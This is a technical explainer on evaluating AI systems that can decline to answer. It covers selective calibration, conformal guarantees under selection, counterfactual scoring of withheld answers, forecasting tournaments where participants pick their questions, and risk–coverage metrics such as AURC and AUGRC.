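Here f(X) is the model's confidence that Y = 1, and g(X) = 1 when the system releases that confidence. In the cancer task, Y is 1 if the patient develops cancer within six years. For a language model, Y would be 1 if the answer is right. The equation must hold at every confidence level p that occurs among the released cases.

A system could come close to this by releasing almost nothing, so Fisch and colleagues add a coverage constraint. They look for the selector g that solves

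$$\min_g \;\text{selective calibration error}(f,g) \quad\text{subject to}\quad E[g(X)] \ge \xi$$

where ξ is the minimum coverage the user will accept, such as 80%.

The model f stays fixed while the selector is trained. The selector is a small neural network whose inputs are the model's confidence scores and several measures of how unusual the case is. The training loss rises when the selector accepts pairs of cases with similar confidence whose outcomes are both far from that confidence. A second term keeps the selector from rejecting everything. The developer then sets a cut-off so that a share ξ of n unlabelled cases passes. The chance that true coverage falls short of ξ by ε or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For 1,000 cases and a shortfall of five percentage points, this bound is less than 1%.

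The loss is only an upper bound on selective calibration error. A prediction of 50% always differs from the outcome by 0.5, so it adds to the loss even if it is perfectly calibrated. Training therefore also pushes the selector to reject some well-calibrated predictions.

Fisch and colleagues wanted the selector to work on data unlike its training data, so they trained it on distorted copies. They changed the contrast of photographs or rotated them, and they varied the weight given to each hospital's lung scans. At each step they updated the selector on the distorted samples with the worst calibration error.

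The selector was tested on two collections of photographs with kinds of corruption absent from its training data, and on 1,337 chest scans from a hospital outside that data. Averaged over coverage levels, calibration error was 18–25% lower than with standard selection rules such as keeping the most confident predictions. Some rules that rejected unusual-looking cases made calibration worse than no abstention. The results are encouraging, but they come from image models, and the only guarantee for the finished selector concerns its coverage, so its calibration error on new data could still be high.

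### Fitting the selector and the correction together

A selector can remove predictions with bad confidence but can't correct that confidence. If a model is overconfident everywhere, no subset of its answers is calibrated. In *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) therefore train a selector together with a recalibrator, a function that corrects the confidence. One of their recalibrators is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single fitted number before turning them into probabilities.

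A single temperature often can't calibrate a model's confidence on all the data. Zollo and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which most data follow one pattern and some outliers follow another. Each group needs a different temperature, so any single temperature leaves some calibration error. Selection alone also leaves error, because the original confidence is wrong in both groups. A system that rejects the outliers and fits the temperature to the rest can reach zero error. Fitting the selector and the temperature one after the other can miss this solution, because a temperature fitted first is a compromise between the groups, and a selector trained first may reject the wrong group.

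In a test of the method on corrupted photographs with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, temperature scaling alone gave an ECE of 0.041, averaged over coverage levels from 50% to 100%. Keeping only the most confident of the temperature-scaled predictions raised the average to 0.048, while training the selector and the temperature together lowered it to 0.026.

On microscope images of cells, the same approach improved calibration but reduced accuracy from about 27% to 22%, because the selector tended to reject confident predictions, which were more often right. A user who wants correct answers might reasonably prefer the system without the selector. Joint training did slightly worse on these images than fitting the temperature first.

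### Choosing a threshold with a limit on errors

Many users would accept a simpler guarantee, such as "at most 5% of the answers are wrong". *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a way to choose an abstention threshold that provides such a guarantee.

The developer first runs the model on held-out questions with known answers, recording an uncertainty score for each response and whether it was right. For each candidate threshold t, the developer counts the n responses with uncertainty at or below t, and the k of these that are wrong. The observed error rate k/n may be low by luck, so the method adds a margin:

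$$B(t) = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

For any one threshold t, the true error rate exceeds B(t) with probability at most γ. The developer picks the largest threshold at which B(t) is at most the target α, because the model then answers the most questions. If no threshold qualifies, the method returns none.

Checking many thresholds makes it more likely that at least one looks good by chance. With K candidates fixed in advance, the method sets γ = δ/K, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof requires the held-out and future questions to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and their order carries no information.

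The formula above, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, is cautious. Dong and Shinnou also use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes from the exact binomial distribution. Suppose 10 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, an observed error rate of 5%. At 95% confidence for a single threshold, Hoeffding's bound is about 14% and the Clopper–Pearson bound is about 8%. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes at least 600 accepted answers with no errors under Hoeffding's bound, and 59 under Clopper–Pearson.

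They tested seven open models on two question-answering datasets. Their uncertainty score was semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. They split each dataset in half at random 100 times, choosing the threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other. The table gives results with the exact bound for three models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

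| Model | Error rate if it answers everything | Target | Error rate among answers | Coverage | Splits with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 5% | 4.4% | 66.1% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 10% | 9.2% | 86.5% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 5% | 4.1% | 39.1% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 10% | 9.0% | 60.8% | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 86 |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 10% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 0 |

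Error rates were mostly just below the target, though weaker models had to decline far more questions to reach it. Vicuna-13B's average error rate exceeded the 5% target on one dataset, and Vicuna-7B's did on the other, where 99 of its 100 splits produced no threshold. These results need not contradict the theorem, under which a split with no threshold counts as a success. If 86 of 100 splits produce no threshold, a 95% guarantee can hold even if 5 of the other 14 exceed the target.

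The experiments also departed from the theorem. Dong and Shinnou tried every observed score as a threshold and used δ for each instead of δ/K. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which checks thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the largest threshold that passes. The low error rates in the table are therefore good experimental evidence, but the proof doesn't cover the procedure that produced them.

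Taking the largest threshold that passes can lead to an error rate above the target. The observed error rate rises with each wrong answer the threshold lets in and falls with each right one, so a high threshold may pass by chance after lower ones have failed. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which this happens to an earlier method, Linear Expectation Constraints. That method is meant to keep the error rate within the target only on average over calibration sets, but in the example the average exceeds the target.

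Their fix starts from a threshold already known to be safe and lets the system accept only a limited number of additional answers, which keeps coverage low. Suppose the target error rate is 10%, there are 1,000 calibration questions, and the safe threshold answers half of them with an error rate of 6%. Their less restrictive formula then permits 20 more calibration answers, which raises coverage by at most about two percentage points.

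### Why an average guarantee can fail on a selection

Conformal prediction also uses held-out data to get a guarantee, but it gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. The method scores each true answer in the held-out data, with higher scores for answers that fit the model's predictions worse. For a new question, it keeps every answer whose score is at or below roughly the 1 − α quantile of those scores. The guarantee holds if the new question is exchangeable with the held-out ones, because the score of its true answer is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

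The probability is an average over all questions, though, and a system may answer only some of them, such as those whose set contains a single candidate. With α = 0.1, about 100 sets in 1,000 miss the true answer. If the system answers 200 of the 1,000 questions, all 100 misses could be among them, a miss rate of 50%. In general, if the system answers a share φ of questions, the miss rate among them can be as high as α/φ.

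This happens in practice. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a drug-discovery dataset on which conformal sets had a nominal miss rate of 1%. Among the compounds that looked promising, because their set contained only the label "active", more than 30% of the sets were wrong. Jin and Ren therefore require the guarantee to hold for the selected cases:

$$P(\,Y_j \in C_j \mid j \text{ is selected}\,) \ge 1-\alpha$$

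where $C_j$ is the prediction set for case j. Selection breaks exchangeability, because the selected case has passed a filter that many calibration examples would have failed. Their method restores it by finding a reference set. It swaps the selected case with each calibration example in turn, reruns the selection rule, and keeps the example if the rule would have selected it in that position. It then builds the prediction set from those examples only. For a model that answers above a fixed confidence threshold, this means calibrating only on questions it would have answered.

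The guarantee holds for any selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration examples. Jin and Ren tested it on screening data for 41,127 compounds, and their sets kept to the guaranteed rate. Ordinary conformal sets left out the true value too often for some selections and too rarely for others. Changing the scoring method could reverse the direction of the error, so a fixed safety margin would not have corrected it.

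Limits on wrong answers raise the same issue. Terven and colleagues note that conformal abstention can control the overall probability of releasing a wrong answer, which differs from the error rate among released answers. A system that answers 20% of questions and gets 40% of those wrong would meet a 10% limit on the overall probability, because it releases a wrong answer on only 8% of all questions. Dong and Shinnou avoid this problem by bounding the error rate among released answers.

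Some guarantees also hold only on average over calibration sets. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) proves such a bound and notes that it may not hold for an individual set. This matters because a developer usually has only one set. Dong and Shinnou's theorem is more useful here, since it limits to δ the chance of getting a set for which its bound fails.

### An error limit is weaker than calibration

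Users can't tell from a limit on the error rate which answers to doubt. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 800 that are certain to be right and 200 that each have a 50% chance of being right. Its error rate is 10%, so it meets a 10% limit whatever confidence it states. If it states 99% confidence on every answer, it is overconfident by 9 percentage points on average, and by 49 points on the 200. Dong and Shinnou's method allows this overconfidence because it uses the uncertainty score only to rank answers.

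Conversely, a selectively calibrated model that answers only when its confidence is at least 90% has an expected error rate of at most 10% on the questions it answers. Selective calibration is therefore more informative than a bound on the error rate, but the methods above only train for it, and the guarantees cover only the error rate.

A method can also meet an overall error limit while making many errors on one group of questions. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a standard method with a single threshold for all questions. When they moderately changed the mix of groups, the method exceeded the 10% limit for individual groups in up to 47% of trials. Their alternative sets separate thresholds for groups defined by topic and difficulty. It never exceeded the limit in 500 trials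 for two models on a science exam, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder exam, one of these models declined every question.

### When the questions change

The guarantees depend on new questions resembling the calibration questions, and a deployed model may soon face different ones. A threshold that keeps errors below 5% on trivia is not guaranteed to do so on legal questions. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that its bound loosens by up to the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration and new questions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If that distance is 0.2, a 5% limit becomes a 25% limit.

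*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) measured how often methods miss their target when the test data differ from the calibration data. With a 10% target, fixed thresholds failed in 15 of 25 configurations when the test data came from later in a dataset than the calibration data. A method that kept adjusting the threshold failed in only one. With calibration on one dataset and testing on another, both approaches failed in 14 of 16 runs, and in the runs that succeeded, the models abstained on almost every question. The models' error rates on the new datasets were 40–84%, so neither method could do much.

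A new prompt can also undo a guarantee. Salem and colleagues found that recalibrating after such a change can restore it, but developers must first notice the change and have fresh questions with known answers. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), the best rules, calibrated partly on deliberately shifted data, still broke a 10% limit in two or three of 27 tests.

### Reporting coverage beside the guarantee

None of these guarantees covers the declined questions. A system can meet its target whether it would have got those questions wrong or got many of them right, and whether its confidence estimates on them are reliable or useless.

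Defenders of scoring only the answered questions reply that evaluators also report coverage, which exposes the simplest abuse, meeting a limit by abstaining. *SHIFT-JEV* recommends reporting coverage together with violations because a rule that always abstains never breaks a limit. In Dong and Shinnou's results, readers can see that Vicuna-13B is not a useful system at a 5% target, because the table shows that it answers only 4.1% of questions. Fisch and colleagues go further and compare selectors at many coverage levels, using the same model and test data.

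Coverage shows how many questions a system declined but not which ones. Fisch and colleagues compared two selectors on the hospital scans, both set to release 90% of predictions. The one that kept the most confident predictions withheld a disproportionate number for patients who later developed cancer, who most needed a prediction. The selector they trained for calibration did this less.

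## Treating declined questions as missing data

An evaluator may instead want to know how well a model would have done if it had been unable to decline. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, call this the counterfactual score. Let S be the score of the model's answer to a question, whether or not the model releases that answer. The counterfactual score is the average of S over the whole test:

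$$E[S] = \varphi\,E[S \mid \text{answered}] + (1-\varphi)\,E[S \mid \text{declined}]$$

The evaluator can measure coverage φ and the average over answered questions. The average over declined questions is missing, and statisticians have methods for estimating missing data.

The main example is a free trial. Two companies each offer an image classifier in a free version that declines some images and a paid version that never declines. A customer who has tried both free versions wants to know which paid version is better. Accuracy on the free answers is a poor guide, because a company can raise it by having the free version decline the hard images.

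In a numerical example, classifier A faces 100 cases. It answers the first 50 and gets them all right. On each of the other 50 it has an 80% chance of declining, so it answers 10 of them and gets 8 right. Its selective accuracy is 58/60, or 97%. It would also have been right on 80% of the 40 cases it declined, so its counterfactual accuracy is 90%.

### Does a withheld guess matter?

One objection is that nobody acts on a guess the model never releases. In 2017, Condessa and colleagues proposed a score that follows this reasoning by giving credit for releasing right answers and withholding wrong ones. Suppose classifier B matches A except that it is right on only 60% of the second 50 cases. B scores higher on this measure, 0.72 to 0.66, because its withheld guesses are worse. A has higher counterfactual accuracy, 0.90 to 0.80.

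Choe and colleagues reply that people sometimes do need the hidden predictions. A self-driving car may hand control to a driver who isn't paying attention, and the car's own prediction is then the only one available. A hospital may want a classifier's opinion on a scan that its radiologists also find unclear. They also cite a US investigation that found 16 incidents in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control back seconds before a crash, so a safety record that leaves out those seconds would make the system look safer than it is.

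They conclude that the choice of score should depend on the use. The objection is a good one for a chatbot whose users only see released answers. But someone comparing two models' knowledge or confidence estimates needs to score both models on the same questions, as the counterfactual score does.

### Two conditions

The answered questions reveal the counterfactual score only under two conditions. The first is that scores are missing at random given the input:

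$$S \perp g \mid X$$

Here X is the question and g is 1 if the model answers it. The model may decline hard questions more often than easy ones, but for any particular question, whether it answers must be unrelated to whether its answer would be right.

Independent test data ensures that this condition holds. For a given question, a classifier's prediction is fixed, so its score depends only on the correct label. The decision to answer depends on the question and perhaps on a random draw, but the label can't influence it because the classifier has never seen the label.

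The second condition, called positivity, is that the model has some chance of answering every question:

$$P(g=1 \mid X) \ge \varepsilon > 0$$

A model that always declines a certain kind of question violates this condition. Its hidden answers to those questions could all be right or all be wrong, and the released answers would look the same. Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to give evaluators a version of the model that reveals its hidden answer in at least a small, agreed share of refusals.

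### The doubly robust estimator

If both conditions hold, an evaluator can estimate the counterfactual score in four steps:

1. Using the answered questions, fit a model that predicts the score from features of the question.
2. Using all the questions, fit a second model that predicts the chance of an answer.
3. Start with the predicted score for every question. Where there was an answer, add the difference between the actual and predicted score, divided by the estimated chance of an answer.
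4. Average the results.

In symbols, with μ̂ for the predicted score and ê for the estimated chance of an answer,

$$\hat\psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu(X_i) + \frac{g_i}{\hat e(X_i)}\bigl(S_i - \hat\mu(X_i)\bigr)\right]$$

The division gives more weight to answers to questions that the language model usually declines. If it answers a certain kind of question only 20% of the time, each answer represents five questions of that kind. The evaluator fits the two models on one part of the data and applies them to another, then swaps the parts.

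The estimator is called doubly robust because it still works if one of the two models is wrong. For classifier A, suppose the first model crudely predicts 96.67% accuracy on every case, so the predicted scores total 96.67. The 50 answers in the first half score 1.67 more than predicted in total, and the 10 in the second half score 1.67 less. Answers in the second half have a weight of five, so the corrected total is 96.67 + 1.67 − 8.33 = 90, which is correct. If the first model is correct and the second is wrong, the total is still 90, because the errors within each half sum to zero before weighting.

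If both models are wrong, the estimate can fail badly. Choe and colleagues simulated two classifiers with selective accuracies of 0.86 and 0.81 but counterfactual accuracies of 0.86 and 0.74, so comparing selective accuracies understated the gap by more than half. When they used flexible models for the two fitting steps, 95% confidence intervals missed the true gap in about 5% of 1,000 repetitions, the expected rate. When they used linear models, which could fit neither pattern, the intervals missed it in every repetition. The flexible models also became unreliable when the lowest probability of answering fell below 20%.

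The method also works for the Brier score. ECE takes an extra step, because it isn't an average of separate scores for each question. An evaluator would have to estimate the total of outcome minus confidence for each bin, counting answers in other bins as zero, and then add up the absolute values of those totals.

### The CIFAR-100 experiment

The researchers then tested the method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They could see the hidden predictions, so they could check the estimates. They compared pairs of classifiers on 5,000 images using a version of the Brier score in which higher is better.

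| Comparison | True difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, confidence thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.005 to 0.018 |
| Same classifier, two random abstention rules | 0 | −0.014 to 0.008 |
| Different classifiers, same type of random rule | −0.029 | −0.051 to −0.028 |

The method was correct in every comparison. In the first, the stricter threshold raised the selective score by 0.06 and cut coverage by 20 percentage points, and the estimate correctly showed no difference in the underlying classifier.

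However, that first result was partly luck. A fixed threshold violates positivity, because the classifier never answers below it. Choe and colleagues explain that the two versions declined similar images and had similar hidden scores on them, 0.604 and 0.576. The second comparison is better evidence, because every image had at least a 20% chance of an answer. In the third, the true difference is barely inside the interval.

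### Bounds when nothing is known about the declined questions

Without these conditions, an evaluator can still work out the best and worst cases. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions and gets 90% of those right. It has answered 54% of the whole test correctly. If all its hidden guesses are wrong, its overall accuracy is 0.54. If they are all right, it is 0.54 + 0.40 = 0.94. In general, with selective accuracy a,

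$$\varphi a \;\le\; \text{overall accuracy} \;\le\; \varphi a + (1-\varphi)$$

The Brier score on a single answer also lies between 0 and 1, so if the average over answered questions is B,

$$\varphi B \;\le\; \text{overall Brier} \;\le\; \varphi B + (1-\varphi)$$

The earlier model that gave 600 answers at 0.9 confidence and withheld 400 at 0.7 shows how wide these ranges are.

| Score | Answered questions | Possible range on the full test | Actual value |
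|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.54 to 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Brier | 0.09 | 0.054 to 0.454 | 0.202 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.16 |

Each range is as wide as the share of questions declined, and a larger test doesn't narrow it. A competitor that answers everything with 70% accuracy could be better or worse than this model. When models decline few questions, the bounds can show which is more accurate. If two models each answer 95% of the questions, with selective accuracies of 95% and 85%, the first scores at least 90% overall and the second at most 86%.

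Assumptions about the hidden guesses narrow the range. If guesses on a four-option test are at least as accurate as chance and no more accurate than the released answers, overall accuracy lies between 0.64 and 0.90. If the evaluator also knows that the model declines only when its confidence in its chosen option is below 0.8, and that this confidence is never below 0.25, each hidden Brier score is between 0.04 and 0.64, and the overall Brier score is between 0.07 and 0.31. These assumptions can be wrong. A model may do worse than chance on trick questions, or decline easy ones because of their wording.

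### Refusals by language models

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question may get an answer in one run and "I don't know" in the next. This helps with positivity, the requirement that every question have some chance of being answered, at least for questions near the border between answering and declining. The model will decline other questions in every run, and if the developer turns random sampling off, this will be true of nearly all the questions it declines.

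An evaluator can separate these cases by running each question many times, then apply the bounds only to the questions the model never answers. Suppose the model always answers 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 450 right. It sometimes answers another 300, with accuracy averaging 60% across those questions, and never answers the other 200. If the first condition holds, its overall accuracy is between 0.63 and 0.83.

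But sampling can violate the first condition. In the proof, the hidden prediction is fixed once the question is given, but a language model's answer varies from run to run, and the same random choices may decide both what it would answer and whether it declines. Suppose a model recalls the composer of an opera and names him correctly in seven runs out of ten, but recalls nothing and declines in the other three. The estimator would give it a perfect score on this question because all its released answers are correct, even though a guess in the other three runs would probably be wrong.

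The condition can also fail when test questions were in the training data. If a developer trains a model to decline questions it got wrong, and some of those questions are also in the test, the model's refusals will depend partly on the answer key. Among questions that look alike, it will tend to decline those it would get wrong. Choe and colleagues recommend private test data, such as a hospital's own patient records.

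The evaluator also needs to record the features of each question that affect both refusal and accuracy. If the fitted models use only the topic, but the language model's refusals also depend on how obscure the names in a question are, refusals will be related to accuracy within a topic. With chatbots, a more direct approach is to ask for a best guess after a refusal, although the request may change the answer.

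### Forecasters who choose their questions

Forecasting tournaments have dealt for years with forecasters choosing which questions to answer. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) notes that they can lower their Brier score without any skill by picking easier questions. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), someone who always states the correct base rate has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on coin tosses but 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time.

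The Good Judgment Project, a US government-funded forecasting tournament on world events, let participants choose which questions to answer. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, count about 458,000 forecasts from more than 4,300 people over three years, with almost 66% of the possible forecaster-question pairs missing. They expect forecasters to pick subjects they know or events that look predictable, which makes the forecasters seem more skilled than they are. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found the project's forecasters overconfident by only about 3%, but this figure covers only the questions they chose to answer.

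Skipped questions can also be informative. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, extended a statistical model of forecasting ability to include which questions each person selected. Good forecasters tended to select more questions than bad ones, and the selections added information about ability beyond the forecasts themselves. A review by Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, lists a related signal, how often someone skips questions that have no correct answer.

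### How tournaments adjust

One approach is to compare people only on questions they all answered. Bo and colleagues point out that this set shrinks as more people take part, and that it may be empty for specialists in different fields.

Another approach is to fill in the missing scores or forecasts. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), people who joined a question late received the median score for the days they had missed. A disease-forecasting tournament described in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* did the same, which gave participants a reason to forecast as soon as they expected to beat the median, but also to stay out if they expected to do worse. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasters, treats a missing forecast as an error by the model. It fills in 50% on questions built from datasets and the crowd's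 forecast on questions from prediction markets. Filling in the crowd's forecast could raise the score of a model that is worse than the crowd, though the best models answer everything.

Organisers can also adjust scores for question difficulty. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average Brier score on each question from each AI system's score. A system that picks only events with a 5% chance and states the base rate then gains nothing over others that do the same. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), ForecastBench used a similar adjustment until March 2026, then moved to an index based on that adjustment. These averages include only the forecasters who answered, so a question that attracts mostly experts will look easier than it is.

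Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates each person's skill along with each question's difficulty and how well the question separates strong forecasters from weak ones. Bo and colleagues applied it to three years of data, and their skill estimates predicted fourth-year Brier scores better than the raw averages did. The method assumes that all the questions test the same skill.

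Since March 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus has scored tournament forecasts against other people's forecasts on the same question, according to its *Scores FAQ*. A forecast earns points for doing better than the others and loses points for doing worse, while a skipped question scores zero. The site adds up each person's points and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each positive total, which encourages people to answer every question. Even so, someone who expects to do worse than the others on a question is better off skipping it.

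Evaluators could apply these adjustments to language models by using other models' results to measure difficulty, but this would miss weaknesses specific to one model. Suppose a model declines 400 of 1,000 questions because they are in a language it barely knows. It gets 90% of the other 600 right, while its competitors average 80%, so it is 10 points ahead after adjusting for difficulty. If it would have got 30% of the 400 right, and the others 80%, it is 14 points behind on the full test.

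## Scores for choosing what to decline

A model that gives 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence scores can't be used to choose which questions to decline, because any threshold will keep either all of its answers or none.

A badly calibrated model can still be good at choosing what to decline. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) describes a model with 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. If 70% of its answers are right, its ECE is 0.31, which is very poor. But if it declines whenever its confidence is below 85%, it gives all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

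The second model is good at ranking, meaning it gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 50% for the model that always gives 70% confidence, and 100% for the one that gives 90% to its right answers and 80% to its wrong ones.

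### Calibration and ranking in 14 chat models

Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models from 2023 and 2024 on five multiple-choice datasets, using two phrasings of each question and almost 600,000 prompts in all. They took the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. Most of the models were overconfident. More accurate models were better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones (the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83), but accuracy had no clear relation to calibration error (correlation −0.21).

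| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 71.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |

The trend has exceptions, such as Mixtral, which was more accurate than the small Llama 3 model but ranked its answers worse. Fourteen models are also too few to show that calibration is unrelated to accuracy. A 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so more accurate models could still be moderately better calibrated.

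The ranking was good enough that abstaining below a confidence threshold improved scores substantially. The researchers gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and −1 or −2 for a wrong answer. They chose each threshold using only 20 questions with known answers.

### A risk–coverage curve from ten answers

To draw a risk–coverage curve, an evaluator sorts a model's answers from most to least confident, then releases them one at a time. The table shows this for Model A, which gets seven of ten questions right. Generalised risk, in the last column, is the number of wrong answers released divided by the total number of questions on the test.

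| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | Right | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | Wrong | 40% | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | Right | 50% | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | Right | 60% | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 0.65 | Wrong | 70% | 0.29 | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | Right | 80% | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | Right | 90% | 0.22 | 0.2 |
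| 0.40 | Wrong | 100% | 0.30 | 0.3 |

Selective risk falls whenever the next answer is right, so its curve is jagged, while generalised risk can only rise or stay level. The confidence figures affect both columns only through how they rank the answers.

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. For a test of n questions it is the average of the selective risks:

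$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\text{wrong answers among the } k \text{ most confident}}{k}$$

Model A's AURC is 0.167.

### The flaw in AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC depends too heavily on a few confident errors. AURC averages the error rates on the k most confident answers, for k from 1 to n, so the most confident answer counts in every error rate and makes up a large share of the first few. On a test of 1,000 questions, an error on the most confident answer adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the confidence ranking.

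They propose the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), which averages the generalised risks instead. An error ranked first then counts only twice as much as one ranked in the middle. Model A's AUGRC is 0.12.

AURC can even give the worse of two rankings a better score. Suppose Models B and C also get seven of the ten questions right. B's errors rank second, ninth and tenth, and C's rank fifth, sixth and eighth.

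| Model | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 0.167 | 0.12 |
| B | 71% | 0.224 | 0.12 |
| C | 62% | 0.183 | 0.14 |

B ranks its answers better than C by AUROC, but one confident error gives it a worse AURC. AUGRC agrees with AUROC when accuracy is equal, because for accuracy a on a large test

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

AUGRC is the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, the first is wrong and has the higher confidence. The formula's second term is the lowest AUGRC a model with a given accuracy can reach, and the first term is the amount that imperfect ranking adds. For Model A, the second term is 0.045 and the first is 0.060. Their sum, 0.105, is slightly below the ten-question average of 0.12 because the formula assumes a smooth curve, while the average moves in steps.

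Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one method got a better AURC than another despite being less accurate and worse at ranking correct answers above errors. The other method made 446 errors, but a handful of very confident ones accounted for most of the harm to its AURC. The photographs in those cases were ambiguous or mislabeled. A few mistakes in a question-answering benchmark's answer key could distort AURC in the same way.

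Still, AURC's ranking of A above B is reasonable if the system will answer very few questions. At 20% coverage, half of B's answers are wrong and none of A's are. AUGRC gives little weight to results at low coverage because it multiplies each selective risk by its coverage before averaging. Neither measure suits every use, though AUGRC is less sensitive to single errors.

### The gap to a perfect selector

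A perfect selector would release every right answer before any wrong one. If the model's accuracy on all questions is a, selective accuracy at coverage c would then be 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the gap between this limit and a model's actual selective accuracy. At 70% coverage, a perfect selector for Model A would release seven right answers. Only five of the seven answers Model A releases are right, so its gap is 2/7, or about 0.29.

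A large gap doesn't always mean the confidence scores are bad. If each of ten answers really has a 70% chance of being right, no score available beforehand can separate those that turn out right from those that turn out wrong. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources: this irreducible uncertainty, a model too weak for the task, scores that rank answers poorly, small samples, and practical problems such as imperfect training or a change in the data.

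In a small test with Gemma 3 4B, an open language model, they measured the area of the gap on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It was 0.107 on the full exam, 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. The larger Gemma 3 12B had a smaller gap on the full exam, 0.082, but it was also more accurate (74.5% compared with 59.6%). Traub and colleagues point out that this measure still depends on accuracy, so the smaller gap is weak evidence of better ranking.

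### Why recalibration rarely improves ranking

If a correction to a model's confidence always maps a higher score to a higher score, the order of the answers stays the same, so at any given coverage the system releases the same answers, with the same errors. For example, squaring all of Model A's confidence scores would change its ECE but not its risk–coverage curve, AURC, AUGRC or AUROC.

Some calibration corrections make ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the scores in a range with one value, so the system can no longer rank those answers and has to choose among them arbitrarily.

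Temperature scaling is a partial exception. It keeps the order of the options within each question, but it can change the order of the top probabilities across questions. Suppose a model gives the three options of one question probabilities of 0.51, 0.49 and almost 0, and those of another 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185. The model is more confident in its answer to the second question. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 2 lowers the top probabilities to about 0.50 and 0.48, so the model is now more confident in its answer to the first. The top probability falls further in the second question because it loses probability to two competing options instead of one.

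In practice, temperature scaling does little to improve a model's choice of what to decline. Rabanser and Papernot found that it lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on a set of photographs but left the gap to the perfect selector almost unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. They found the same pattern for Gemma 3 4B when they used five fine-tuned copies.

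Ranking answers better requires information that the original score leaves out. An ensemble gets it from disagreement between models, and a separate predictor can get it from a model's internal activations. A correction that varies by topic can also help, because lowering confidence on some topics and raising it on others reorders the answers. Rabanser and Papernot suggest a related test. If a second model can predict the first model's errors better than the first model's own confidence does, the first model's ranking can be improved.

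### Putting a price on wrong answers

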